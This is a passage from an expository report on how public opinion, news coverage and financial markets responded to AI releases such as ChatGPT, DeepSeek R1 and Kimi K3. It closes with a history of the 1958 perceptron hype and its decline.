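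Opinions about the direction of the effect were mildly negative all year. They dipped in March and April, around the time of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and then recovered. Coverage in the Dutch press rose at first and then declined, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell. Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic in the news or among readers. Grady and Castro had expected the panic to be most volatile after May 2023, but Dutch opinion became milder.

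The researchers offer several reasons why no panic appeared. People expected chatbots to affect mainly highly skilled workers, whereas moral panics usually concern vulnerable groups such as children. Journalists and governments may also have learned to handle new technology more calmly, or a panic may not have started yet.

### Which newspaper people read made little difference

To estimate how much each respondent had read about ChatGPT, Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles that the Dutch outlets published between January and October 2023. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey round, then added up the results. Someone who reads a newspaper with 12 such articles six days a week and a website with 10 three days a week scores 72 + 30 = 102. The researchers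 took the logarithm of each score so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results.

The researchers used software to translate each sentence in the articles that named ChatGPT into English and label its tone positive, neutral or negative. On 100 sentences, its labels agreed fairly well with a person's. The size of the effect that an article predicted was harder to measure, so they used two crude stand-ins: the strength of the article's tone in either direction, and its balance of "strong" and "weak" words from an existing word list. On the first measure, an article that calmly predicts that ChatGPT will transform every office scores zero.

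News exposure did help people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among respondents who had not heard of it by the previous round, a predicted 45% of those with fairly low exposure (one standard deviation below average) heard of it by the next, compared with 54% of those with fairly high exposure. Education mattered much more, as having a higher education rather than a mid-level one multiplied the odds of learning about ChatGPT by about 2.5, while an extra standard deviation of news exposure multiplied them by about 1.2.

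The researchers detected no link between people's newspapers and what they thought of ChatGPT. One standard deviation more exposure to strongly toned news changed the size of the effect people expected by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.04. The measure based on strong and weak words gave less precise estimates that were also compatible with no effect. Exposure to negative or positive articles did not noticeably shift people's views in the direction of the coverage.

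Poor measurement can push an estimated effect towards zero, and it may have done so here. The researchers recorded reading habits only once, did not know which articles anyone had opened, and did not score the content of television news. Still, the same sort of exposure score predicted who would learn about ChatGPT, so it captured some relevant information.

A more serious problem is that the study compares readers of different outlets. If every Dutch newspaper gave much the same impression of ChatGPT, the coverage could have changed everyone's expectations without producing any difference between readers. That would fit the rise in expected impact in early 2023, but so would word of mouth or the release of the stronger model GPT-4 in March. The study is therefore good evidence that people's choice of newspaper mattered little, but weak evidence that news as a whole did not matter.

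### Why users were more hopeful

Personal use was much more clearly associated with opinion than news was. For *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?*, Azrout and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,489 Dutch adults in the early months of ChatGPT. Just over half had heard of it, and only one in ten had used it. On average, respondents expected its effect on society to be large and negative, and having used ChatGPT was the main predictor of a positive view. The sample may overlap with that of the Dubèl study, which Azrout also worked on and which also came from the University of Amsterdam.

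Perhaps people tried ChatGPT, found it useful and became more hopeful, as the explanation based on the product's quality would predict. But the same result can appear when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of every 100 people are hopeful about AI, and six of them try ChatGPT, along with four of the other 80. One person in ten is then a user, as in the Dutch survey. Six in ten users are hopeful, compared with 14 of the 90 non-users, or about one in six.

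The people most likely to try ChatGPT also had other things in common. Younger, male and highly educated respondents were more aware of it, and many of them probably had essays to write or office work it could help with. A bricklayer could try the same chatbot and reasonably conclude that it was not much use. Using it can also lower expectations. Altman said that people see the weaknesses after a hundred uses.

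A panel survey could separate persuasion from self-selection by comparing how opinions changed among people who tried ChatGPT for the first time and people who never tried it. Dubèl and colleagues asked in every round whether respondents had used ChatGPT, so their data suit this comparison. But their analysis grouped users with people who had only heard of it, so it doesn't separate the two.

Self-selection also complicates comparisons between experts and the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each judge 15 of 71 short descriptions of possible AI developments, such as AI creating many jobs or seeing humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial. Working on AI may lead people to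 expect more of it, but people who expect a lot of AI are also more likely to make it their career.

Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, and others that linked familiarity with AI to more trust in it. These findings could both be true if people who follow the news closely learn about fraud and job losses, while people who use a chatbot mostly learn that it is good at tasks such as writing emails.

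Many people expected generative AI to have large effects without using it much. In 2024 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveyed people in several countries. Most respondents expected generative AI to have a significant impact on nearly every sector of society (Euronews, 2024). Yet only about 11% used it for each of the most common purposes, such as asking factual questions or playing around. Personal experience can't have been the main source of such broad expectations, because few people had tried generative AI in hospitals, courts or government offices.

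### Experiments with framed articles

An experiment avoids the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning what people read. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people, chosen to match the German working population in age and gender, one of six invented newspaper articles about factory robots that work alongside people. Each article was a few sentences long. Three were favourable and three unfavourable, and they dealt with accidents, jobs or workers' freedom to decide how to do their work.

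Participants first rated the article itself and then gave their views on such robots in general. Those who read an alarming article easily recognised that it was alarming, but it barely changed what they thought of the robots. Brauner and colleagues measured the effect of the framing with Pillai's trace, which, when there are two groups, runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the share of variation in the answers that the difference between the groups explains. It was 0.383 for ratings of the article and 0.050 for opinions about the robots.

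On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read a favourable article rated the overall value of robots at 60.0 on average, compared with 56.8 after an unfavourable one, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Average ratings of benefits were 64.8 and 62.8, respectively. Perceived risk differed most, by 5.6 points. According to the paper's text, unfavourable articles raised it, but the printed averages are higher after favourable ones. Perhaps the researchers reported the averages for safety, the reverse of risk. People's existing trust in robots predicted how risky they found them, whichever kind of article they had read.

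These effects are small even though the articles made contradictory forecasts. One said that serious injuries would fall by 30% and another that they would rise by 30%. A reader who believed either forecast would have good reason to change their mind, yet the overall value moved by only three points. Participants may have distrusted an unfamiliar newspaper or given one article little weight compared with everything they already knew about robots.

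The experiment had no control group that read a neutral article or no article, so it can't show whether the favourable articles raised opinions or the unfavourable ones lowered them. Participants read only one article and answered within minutes, whereas a newspaper reader in February 2023 could come across several articles about chatbots every day. The experiment therefore can't show whether small effects accumulate over months of coverage or fade before the next article.

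Bareis argued that the open letter's warnings of a future AI catastrophe drew attention away from present harms such as fraud and discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such warnings have this effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with about 10,800 people in all, participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case.

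That result counts against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between subjects. It also shows that a headline can shift people's worries slightly towards its own subject, consistent with the small effects in the robot study. It doesn't show that newspapers and parliaments can deal with both subjects at once, since front-page space is limited. None of these experiments involved investing money, so they can't show whether enthusiastic articles make people more willing to invest.

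### What people expected by 2026

The largest recorded change in Americans' feelings about AI came soon after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had used it. The polling organisation Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

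Personal use probably caused little of that rise. Only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, according to Pew, so for users alone to account for the 14-point increase, more than three-quarters of them would have had to become mainly concerned. News and conversation must have influenced many people who had not used it. Pew's result is consistent with the Dutch study, because alarm that reached readers of every newspaper would have raised concern without creating a difference between them.

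Concern has stayed at about the same level since. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. Meanwhile, use grew. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national poll by Elon University, found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

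Pew's figures did not shift towards excitement about AI as tens of millions of people began using chatbots. The first Dutch users of ChatGPT were therefore probably hopeful largely because of the kind of people they were, rather than because they had used it. Using chatbots may still have made people more hopeful, with bad news cancelling the effect.

People may also judge their own use separately from AI's effect on everyone else. In the Elon poll, most people were generally positive about their own use of chatbots, for example because it had helped them learn new things. Yet 64% of adults agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. People can learn from using a chatbot whether it helps them write a letter, but they learn very little about how widespread use will affect work or friendship.

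Worries about AI, like alarming headlines about it, often imply that people expect it to be very capable. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 through the polling company YouGov. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, 64% worried that AI would cost people jobs, and this worry increased with education. The most common hope, chosen by 48%, was that AI would cure diseases such as cancer, which would also require a very capable system.

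Other polls found the same combination of high expectations and worry about jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 American adults for Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs, and overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the Netherlands, one adult in ten had used ChatGPT in early 2023. *Nearly a quarter of Dutch population use AI programs such as ChatGPT* (Statistics Netherlands) reports that 23% of people aged 12 and over had used AI programs to make text, images or video in 2024. By February 2026, 75% of Dutch adults expected AI to eliminate certain jobs and 57% expected it to raise productivity, but very few expected to lose their own job entirely, according to *Just 4% of the Dutch think AI will kill off their job completely*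 (Dutch News, 2026).

### The gap between the public and people who build AI

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed the public and its own staff about their expectations of AI, using mostly the same questions. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults and 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

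The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. According to a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up to an online panel, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff had no such option but could skip a question. The public's 39% is therefore a share of people with an opinion, and the share of all adults who expected such a discovery was lower.

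Public expectations were also still rising. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points in a month. That rise is probably too large to be chance alone, though two samples from the same panel can differ in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

The researchers also used Anthropic's own economic model to calculate the growth in the American economy in 2030 that each person's answers implied. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Respondents did not give these figures themselves, and a different model would produce different figures from the same answers. Still, the public's median is about twice the 2 to 3% a year usual in recent decades. Most Americans without a stake in an AI company therefore expected more than a small change from AI.

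Sacher and colleagues think the gap reflects different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. Staff use the most advanced models every day, and among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of American adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. These answers are better evidence for the explanation than forecasts because they describe what people have already experienced.

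Staff may also judge their own company's product more generously, and much of their work is programming, which suits AI unusually well. People who expected little of AI were unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and those who work there can profit if it succeeds. Self-selection probably accounts for part of the gap in forecasts, as it did for the first Dutch users of ChatGPT, but one survey of current staff can't show how much.

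## Share prices around AI releases

Investors who misjudge a company lose money, so they have more reason to be careful than people answering a survey. Share prices also change every day, so researchers can see how they moved in the days after a release. Prices mostly reflect commercial expectations, mainly those of professional investors.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a share, comparing its return (the percentage change in its price) after the news with the return it would normally have had. They first use several months of past prices to estimate the share's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 has typically risen by 1.2% when the market rose by 1%. For each day after the news, they multiply beta by the market's return to get the normal return, then subtract that from the actual return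 to get the abnormal return. The sum of the abnormal returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a company with a beta of 1.2 announces a new product on a day when the market rises 3% and the company's shares rise 5%. The normal return is 3.6%, so the abnormal return is 1.4%. The next day the market falls 1% and the shares fall only 0.6%. The normal return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is 0.6%, and the total abnormal return over the two days is 2%.

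The sum measures the effect of the news only if the news surprised investors, since the price already reflects whatever they expected. That news must also be the only news in the window that moved these shares differently from the rest of the market. Unrelated news may average out across a study of 500 mergers, but not in a study of a single event such as ChatGPT's release.

Subtracting the market's return also removes any effect that all companies share. If ChatGPT had made every share 2% more valuable, every abnormal return would be zero. An event study can therefore show which companies investors expected to gain more than others, but not how much investors expected from AI as a whole.

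### Companies whose staff did work that ChatGPT could speed up

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, studied whether investors favoured companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could help with or take over. To score each company's exposure, they took 19,265 tasks that make up 923 occupations from an American government database and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rate each one. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on top of ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. For example, adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scored 1 and connecting heating equipment scored 0. Of all the tasks, 14% scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5.

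An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a company's exposure is the average exposure of its staff. The researchers identified employees' jobs from online profiles such as those on LinkedIn. If half of a company's staff do a job that scores 60% and half do one that scores 10%, the company scores 35%, the average for the 2,518 companies in the study. Among the 100 largest, IBM, Intuit and 3M scored high, and Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla scored low.

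The researchers then built a hypothetical portfolio from the rankings on 29 November 2022, the day before the release. It combined shares in the most exposed fifth of companies with short sales of the least exposed fifth, which are sales of borrowed shares that profit if the price falls. The portfolio makes money whenever the first group does better than the second, even if the whole market is falling.

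From 30 November to 14 December, the portfolio earned 0.44% a day after adjustment for the market, which compounds to nearly 5% over the eleven trading days, including the release day. When the researchers also adjusted for four other patterns in share returns, such as the difference between large and small companies, the gain was 0.35% a day. With the same adjustments, it was 0.38% when they left out technology and professional-service companies. Exposed companies also beat unexposed ones in the same industry, so a rally in technology shares does not fully explain the gain.

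The gap between the two groups was absent in the weeks before the release and persisted through the three months after it. The first version of *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) reported that the portfolio had gained over 9% by the end of March 2023. It rose again in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. A brief burst of enthusiasm would have faded within three months, but that period is too short to rule out an overvaluation lasting years.

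### What else happened in those two weeks

On the day ChatGPT was released, bigger financial news came from Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, who said that afternoon that the central bank might slow its interest-rate rises as soon as December. CBS News' *Stocks surge after Powell says Fed will slow down interest-rate hikes* reported that the S&P 500 gained 3.1% and the Nasdaq 4.4%. The window also includes new inflation figures on 13 December and ends on the day the Federal Reserve announced its next interest-rate decision.

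Lower interest rates raise the value of distant profits most, so they favour companies whose high share prices depend on future growth. Exposed companies tended to be of this kind, with few physical assets and high share prices relative to what they owned. Eisfeldt and colleagues controlled for both characteristics and got nearly the same result, which makes interest rates an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. They also found no such gap between exposed and other companies in the periods just before and after, but those periods did not contain the same interest rate news.

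The daily gains have a t-statistic of 4.7, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. They were too consistent to be ordinary noise, but the test can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other news that favoured companies with many office workers during the same eleven days. The finance professor Paul Whelan, who discussed the paper at a conference in Hong Kong, recommended studying more events. In his slides, *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Whelan (2025) also asked whether investors had come to expect higher profits or had only accepted a lower return, and suggested looking at analysts' profit forecasts to find out.

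If ChatGPT caused the gain, it is unclear why the gain came in December, when programmers had already been able to use similar models for almost a year. Investors could learn little new about what the software could do, but they learned that ordinary people wanted to use it, and many probably learned that it existed. Eisfeldt and colleagues chose a two-week window because of public attention. Daily mentions of ChatGPT or GPT on Twitter passed 100,000 within days and were still at 50,000 two weeks later. The timing suggests that the free public release informed investors in much the same way as it informed everyone else. Testing this further would require checking whether exposed companies also gained when OpenAI released its earlier models.

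Later events support the investors' guess about who would benefit. After the release, companies with more exposed staff advertised fewer of the exposed jobs, and their profits rose more than those of other companies. But investors can guess correctly which companies will benefit and still misjudge by how much. The study measures changes in relative prices, not whether the prices were right, and a 5% gain on an already overpriced share makes it more overpriced.

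### DeepSeek R1 and the missing week

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that others can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematical and scientific tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1-preview model. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% on 27 January. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared this episode with the release of another Chinese model eighteen months later. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), he attributes the fall to the model's low cost, because if a company could train a leading model so cheaply, the world might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

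The American market was open on four days between the release and the crash, and Nvidia's shares rose on the first three. DeepSeek had already published its estimate that the final training run of R1's base model cost $5.6 million in a technical report dated 27 December 2024, a month before the crash. If prices had responded to information as soon as it was public, they should have fallen by early January, or on 21 January at the latest.

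In the meantime, outside researchers tested the model. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free chatbot app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, according to a Reuters report in The Kathmandu Post, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia on 24 January. The post had only 35 readers the next day, but well-known investors then shared it with millions of followers, according to a MarketWatch article quoted in Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*.

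Emanuel's post is a weak explanation of the whole fall. The selling began in Asia, where the Japanese investment group SoftBank closed down 8.3%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek was also only part of the post's argument. Large investors had their own analysts, who spent the same weekend reading about DeepSeek. The post may just have been the most widely shared account.

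One explanation for the delay is that investors were waiting for better evidence. DeepSeek had a reason to exaggerate, and the independent tests and the app's popularity later made its claims more credible. Another explanation is that each investor was waiting to see how the others would interpret the news. An investor who was sure on 21 January that R1 was bad for Nvidia would still have lost money by selling short that day and buying back on the 23rd. Under either explanation, the release itself had little effect on the price, which changed once people agreed on what the release meant. The first explanation reflects better on the market, but daily prices can't distinguish between the two.

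Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 at once, while the wider public reaction peaked on 27 January, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social network posts. The study took that date from app rankings, share prices and press coverage, so the date isn't independent evidence that public attention came before the fall in prices. The fall was probably both a cause and a result of the attention that day.

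### Kimi K3, where the reaction was immediate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and prices moved almost at once. Moonshot planned to make the weights public and, unlike DeepSeek, set its prices close to those of the leading American models. Taboga sets the market's movements around the two releases side by side:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
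|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the losses fell on different companies. In January 2025 they were concentrated among chipmakers and other suppliers of computing power. In July 2026 the biggest losers were Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that sell models much like Moonshot's. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also build open models, but they earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about the cost of producing AI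 and K3 as news about one more competitor.

This contrast arises partly because the table has no prices for Zhipu or MiniMax in January 2025, so we can't tell whether their shares would have fallen after R1 too. Investors may also have reacted faster in 2026 because they had learned from R1 to watch Chinese releases, or because K3's implications were easier to work out.

Taboga warns that these figures are unadjusted returns, without the normal return subtracted as in an event study. Both windows were in an earnings season, when many companies report their profits. The K3 window also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. These events could have enlarged the reaction or hidden part of it, so the effect of the releases could be smaller or larger than the falls.

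A rough adjustment suggests that the warning matters much more for K3. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, the S&P 500's 1.5% fall in both windows implies a normal return of −3% for Nvidia. That leaves an abnormal return of −14% after R1 but only −1.6% after K3, which is an ordinary movement for Nvidia over two days. The real abnormal return after R1 was probably even more negative, because Nvidia itself caused most of the index's fall. The company lost $593 billion in value, roughly 1.1% of the value of the whole S&P 500, as investors changed their minds about AI hardware rather than the economy.

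### Demand for chips after R1

Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected the world to need fewer chips were wrong about demand. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. Taboga also reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many companies' models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. Over that period, the four leading American laboratories' closed models (those whose parameters are secret) fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic to 23%, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold.

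Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, cheaper tokens made new uses of AI worthwhile, and models that reason at length or carry out long tasks use many more tokens for each request. This argument was already known in January 2025, but probably few of the investors who sold Nvidia shares that Monday believed it.

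Growing demand does not prove that Nvidia's price before the fall was right. A share price also depends on profit margins and how long growth will last, and one year of revenue is not enough to determine either. We also don't know how many chips Nvidia would have sold if R1 had never appeared.

### Twenty-nine releases

Studying many releases together is one way to deal with unrelated news. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) did this in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, comparing 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI with 36 releases by other companies. They measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price had followed an index of growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, rather than by what its employees do. They built the index from OpenRouter's records of tokens, spending and users. Their share-price data run from March 2024 to March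 2026, so they cover the release of R1 but not those of ChatGPT or K3.

In the five trading days after a release by one of the five leading companies, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies gained 1.7% more than those in the least exposed fifth. After adjustment for the usual patterns in share returns, the difference fell to 0.9% and was only weakly significant. Measured from five days before the release, the gap reached about 3.5%, so perhaps half of it opened before anyone could use the new model. Investors often hear rumours of a release, and companies sometimes announce one in advance. Rising enthusiasm for AI might also influence the release date, if companies prefer to launch products at such times.

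Releases don't account for most of the difference between the two groups. Over the whole period, exposed companies beat unexposed ones by 0.60% a week. When Borri and colleagues left out every week with a release by a leading company, the difference was still 0.34%. Investors therefore seem to have steadily revised their views between launches too, perhaps as they saw how much people used the models. To test whether the difference reflected popular excitement, the researchers also took account of Google searches for artificial intelligence when they measured exposure. The difference rose slightly, to 0.69% a week. However, searches are a crude measure of excitement and don't capture what professional investors tell each other.

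Borri's team and Eisfeldt's team both found that exposed companies gained, but they classed different kinds of companies as exposed. In Borri's scores, AppLovin, which helps the makers of mobile apps sell advertising, ranked highest among large American companies, while the chipmaker AMD was among the lowest. When Borri's team converted its scores into scores for occupations, the result had almost no correlation with task-based scores, including those of Eisfeldt's team. Thirteen weekly observations are very few for estimating how a volatile share responds to anything, so many individual scores must be close to noise. Averaging about 680 companies in each group removes much of that noise, so the group results are more credible than any one company's ranking.

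### Bonds and the difference between open and closed models

Government bonds offer a different test of investors' expectations, because their yields (the interest that investors earn on them) depend on the whole economy. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and the government would have to pay more interest to borrow from them. The same would happen if they expected AI to end the world. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term American yields instead fell around major releases, by a total of about 1.5 percentage points across those in 2023 and 2024.

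Almost all of those models were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, and the two roughly cancelled out. The pattern did not depend on how strong the model was. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been responding to who would profit from it or how widely it would spread.

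This result needs a lot of caution. Björkegren used a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release. The 47 windows total 1,457 days, but there were only about 700 trading days between late 2022 and August 2025, so an average day belongs to two windows. Björkegren designed the regression to separate overlapping windows, but very few days fell outside them to serve as a baseline. Inflation and central-bank decisions also move bond yields far more than 0.1 points, and some will have coincided with releases by chance.

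### Taking ChatGPT away

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The product had not changed and people could still read about it, so the ban comes fairly close to a test of the effect of access alone.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues, found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. That is nearly twice what exposed American companies had gained from ChatGPT's release, which seems too much for the temporary loss of a chatbot. Investors may have feared a permanent ban, or one covering the whole European Union. The ban also came weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed and Credit Suisse was rescued,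 when share prices were unusually volatile, and Italy has few large listed companies over which to average out such shocks.

The ban was also easy to get around. In another 2023 study, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also used tools that hide a user's location more over the same period. If programmers' output fell for only two days, most of the 9% must reflect investors' fears about what might happen next.

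### Tokens that had nothing to do with OpenAI

Some of the assets that gained most after ChatGPT's release had no connection to it. Several cryptocurrency projects that describe themselves as AI projects sell their own publicly traded tokens. None of these tokens gave its owner a share of OpenAI's revenue. In *The influence of ChatGPT on artificial intelligence related crypto assets*, Aman Saggu and Lennart Ante (2023) compared the tokens with a weighted mix of other cryptocurrencies whose prices had moved similarly before the launch. The AI tokens gained 10.7% to 15.6% more than the mix in the first month and 35.5% to 41.3% more over two months.

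The comparison with other cryptocurrencies matters because the whole crypto market recovered in January 2023, two months after the exchange FTX collapsed. Saggu and Ante also found that Google searches for AI helped explain the tokens' prices after the launch. Buyers could have reasoned that ChatGPT made every AI project more promising, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted something with "AI" in its description, much as some investors in the late 1990s bought companies that had added ".com" to their names.

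This price movement looks more like hype than any other after November 2022. But the markets for these tokens are tiny, and a modest number of enthusiasts can move a price by 40%. Nvidia's shareholders had billions of dollars at stake and large research departments, so token prices are a poor guide to what those shareholders were thinking.

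## Earlier booms in AI and how they ended

Investors and governments had backed AI heavily several times before ChatGPT, and more than once they lost much of their money. Four earlier booms are useful comparisons with the present one. They centered on the perceptron, a learning machine announced in 1958; the expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s; IBM's Watson; and self-driving cars, whose first boom ended around 2022. In each, promoters showed an impressive result and then sought money by promising much more. The booms differed in who could try the technology and in what ended the enthusiasm.

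### The perceptron and the Navy's press event

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron as a simplified model of the brain. A grid of light sensors sent signals along randomly chosen connections to "association units", which passed signals to a response unit. The response unit multiplied each signal by a number called a weight, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, the machine adjusted the weights slightly. The perceptron was an early neural network, and engineers still train the far larger networks behind chatbots by adjusting weights to reduce errors.

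In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the perceptron, presented it to journalists in Washington. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on a $2 million IBM computer. In one test, the program correctly identified whether a randomly placed square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *The New Yorker* called it the first serious rival to the human brain.

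Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he and the Navy had also made large claims. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), which went only to government agencies, contractors and contributors, described a system "capable of perceiving, recognizing and identifying its surroundings" as already demonstrated and proven, although the pilot machine was about a year from completion. Rosenblatt (1958) used his laboratory's magazine to introduce a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, defended the publicity three decades later, when he told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support.

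The test with the squares was easier than it sounded. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains that the perceptron treated two images as alike if they lit many of the same sensors. It could therefore tell left from right, but it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size. The reporters could not find this out because they could not show the program a picture of their own.

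Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the opposition to Rosenblatt's perceptron. They favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), they proved that perceptrons could not do some simple tasks.

The best-known example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights works. Rosenblatt's design could solve this small problem with an association unit connected to both inputs, but this becomes impractical for large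 pictures. To determine whether an odd number of sensors is lit, at least one association unit would have to be connected to every sensor.

### Whether the book killed the perceptron

In the usual story, Rosenblatt exaggerated what perceptrons could do, Minsky and Papert's book showed that he was wrong, and funding went elsewhere until the 1980s. Minsky encouraged this view, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons before the book "put a stop to those".

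The dates don't fit this story well. Olazaran found that two of the main rival groups, at the Stanford Research Institute and under Bernard Widrow at Stanford University, had given up neural networks before the book appeared. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had already chosen symbolic AI, and the Navy would pay for Rosenblatt's small projects but not for the bigger machines he wanted. The Mansfield amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget then restricted funding to research with direct military relevance. A university colleague recalled that Rosenblatt's grants, once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, "melted like summer snow".

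Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* (1969) partly because they saw funding and effort being wasted on neural networks. The book's proofs dealt mainly with perceptrons that had a single layer of adjustable weights. David Block, who took Rosenblatt's side, replied in 1970 that machines with several layers were still mostly unexplored. He was right, but nobody then had a good way to train them, which gave funders a real reason to hesitate.

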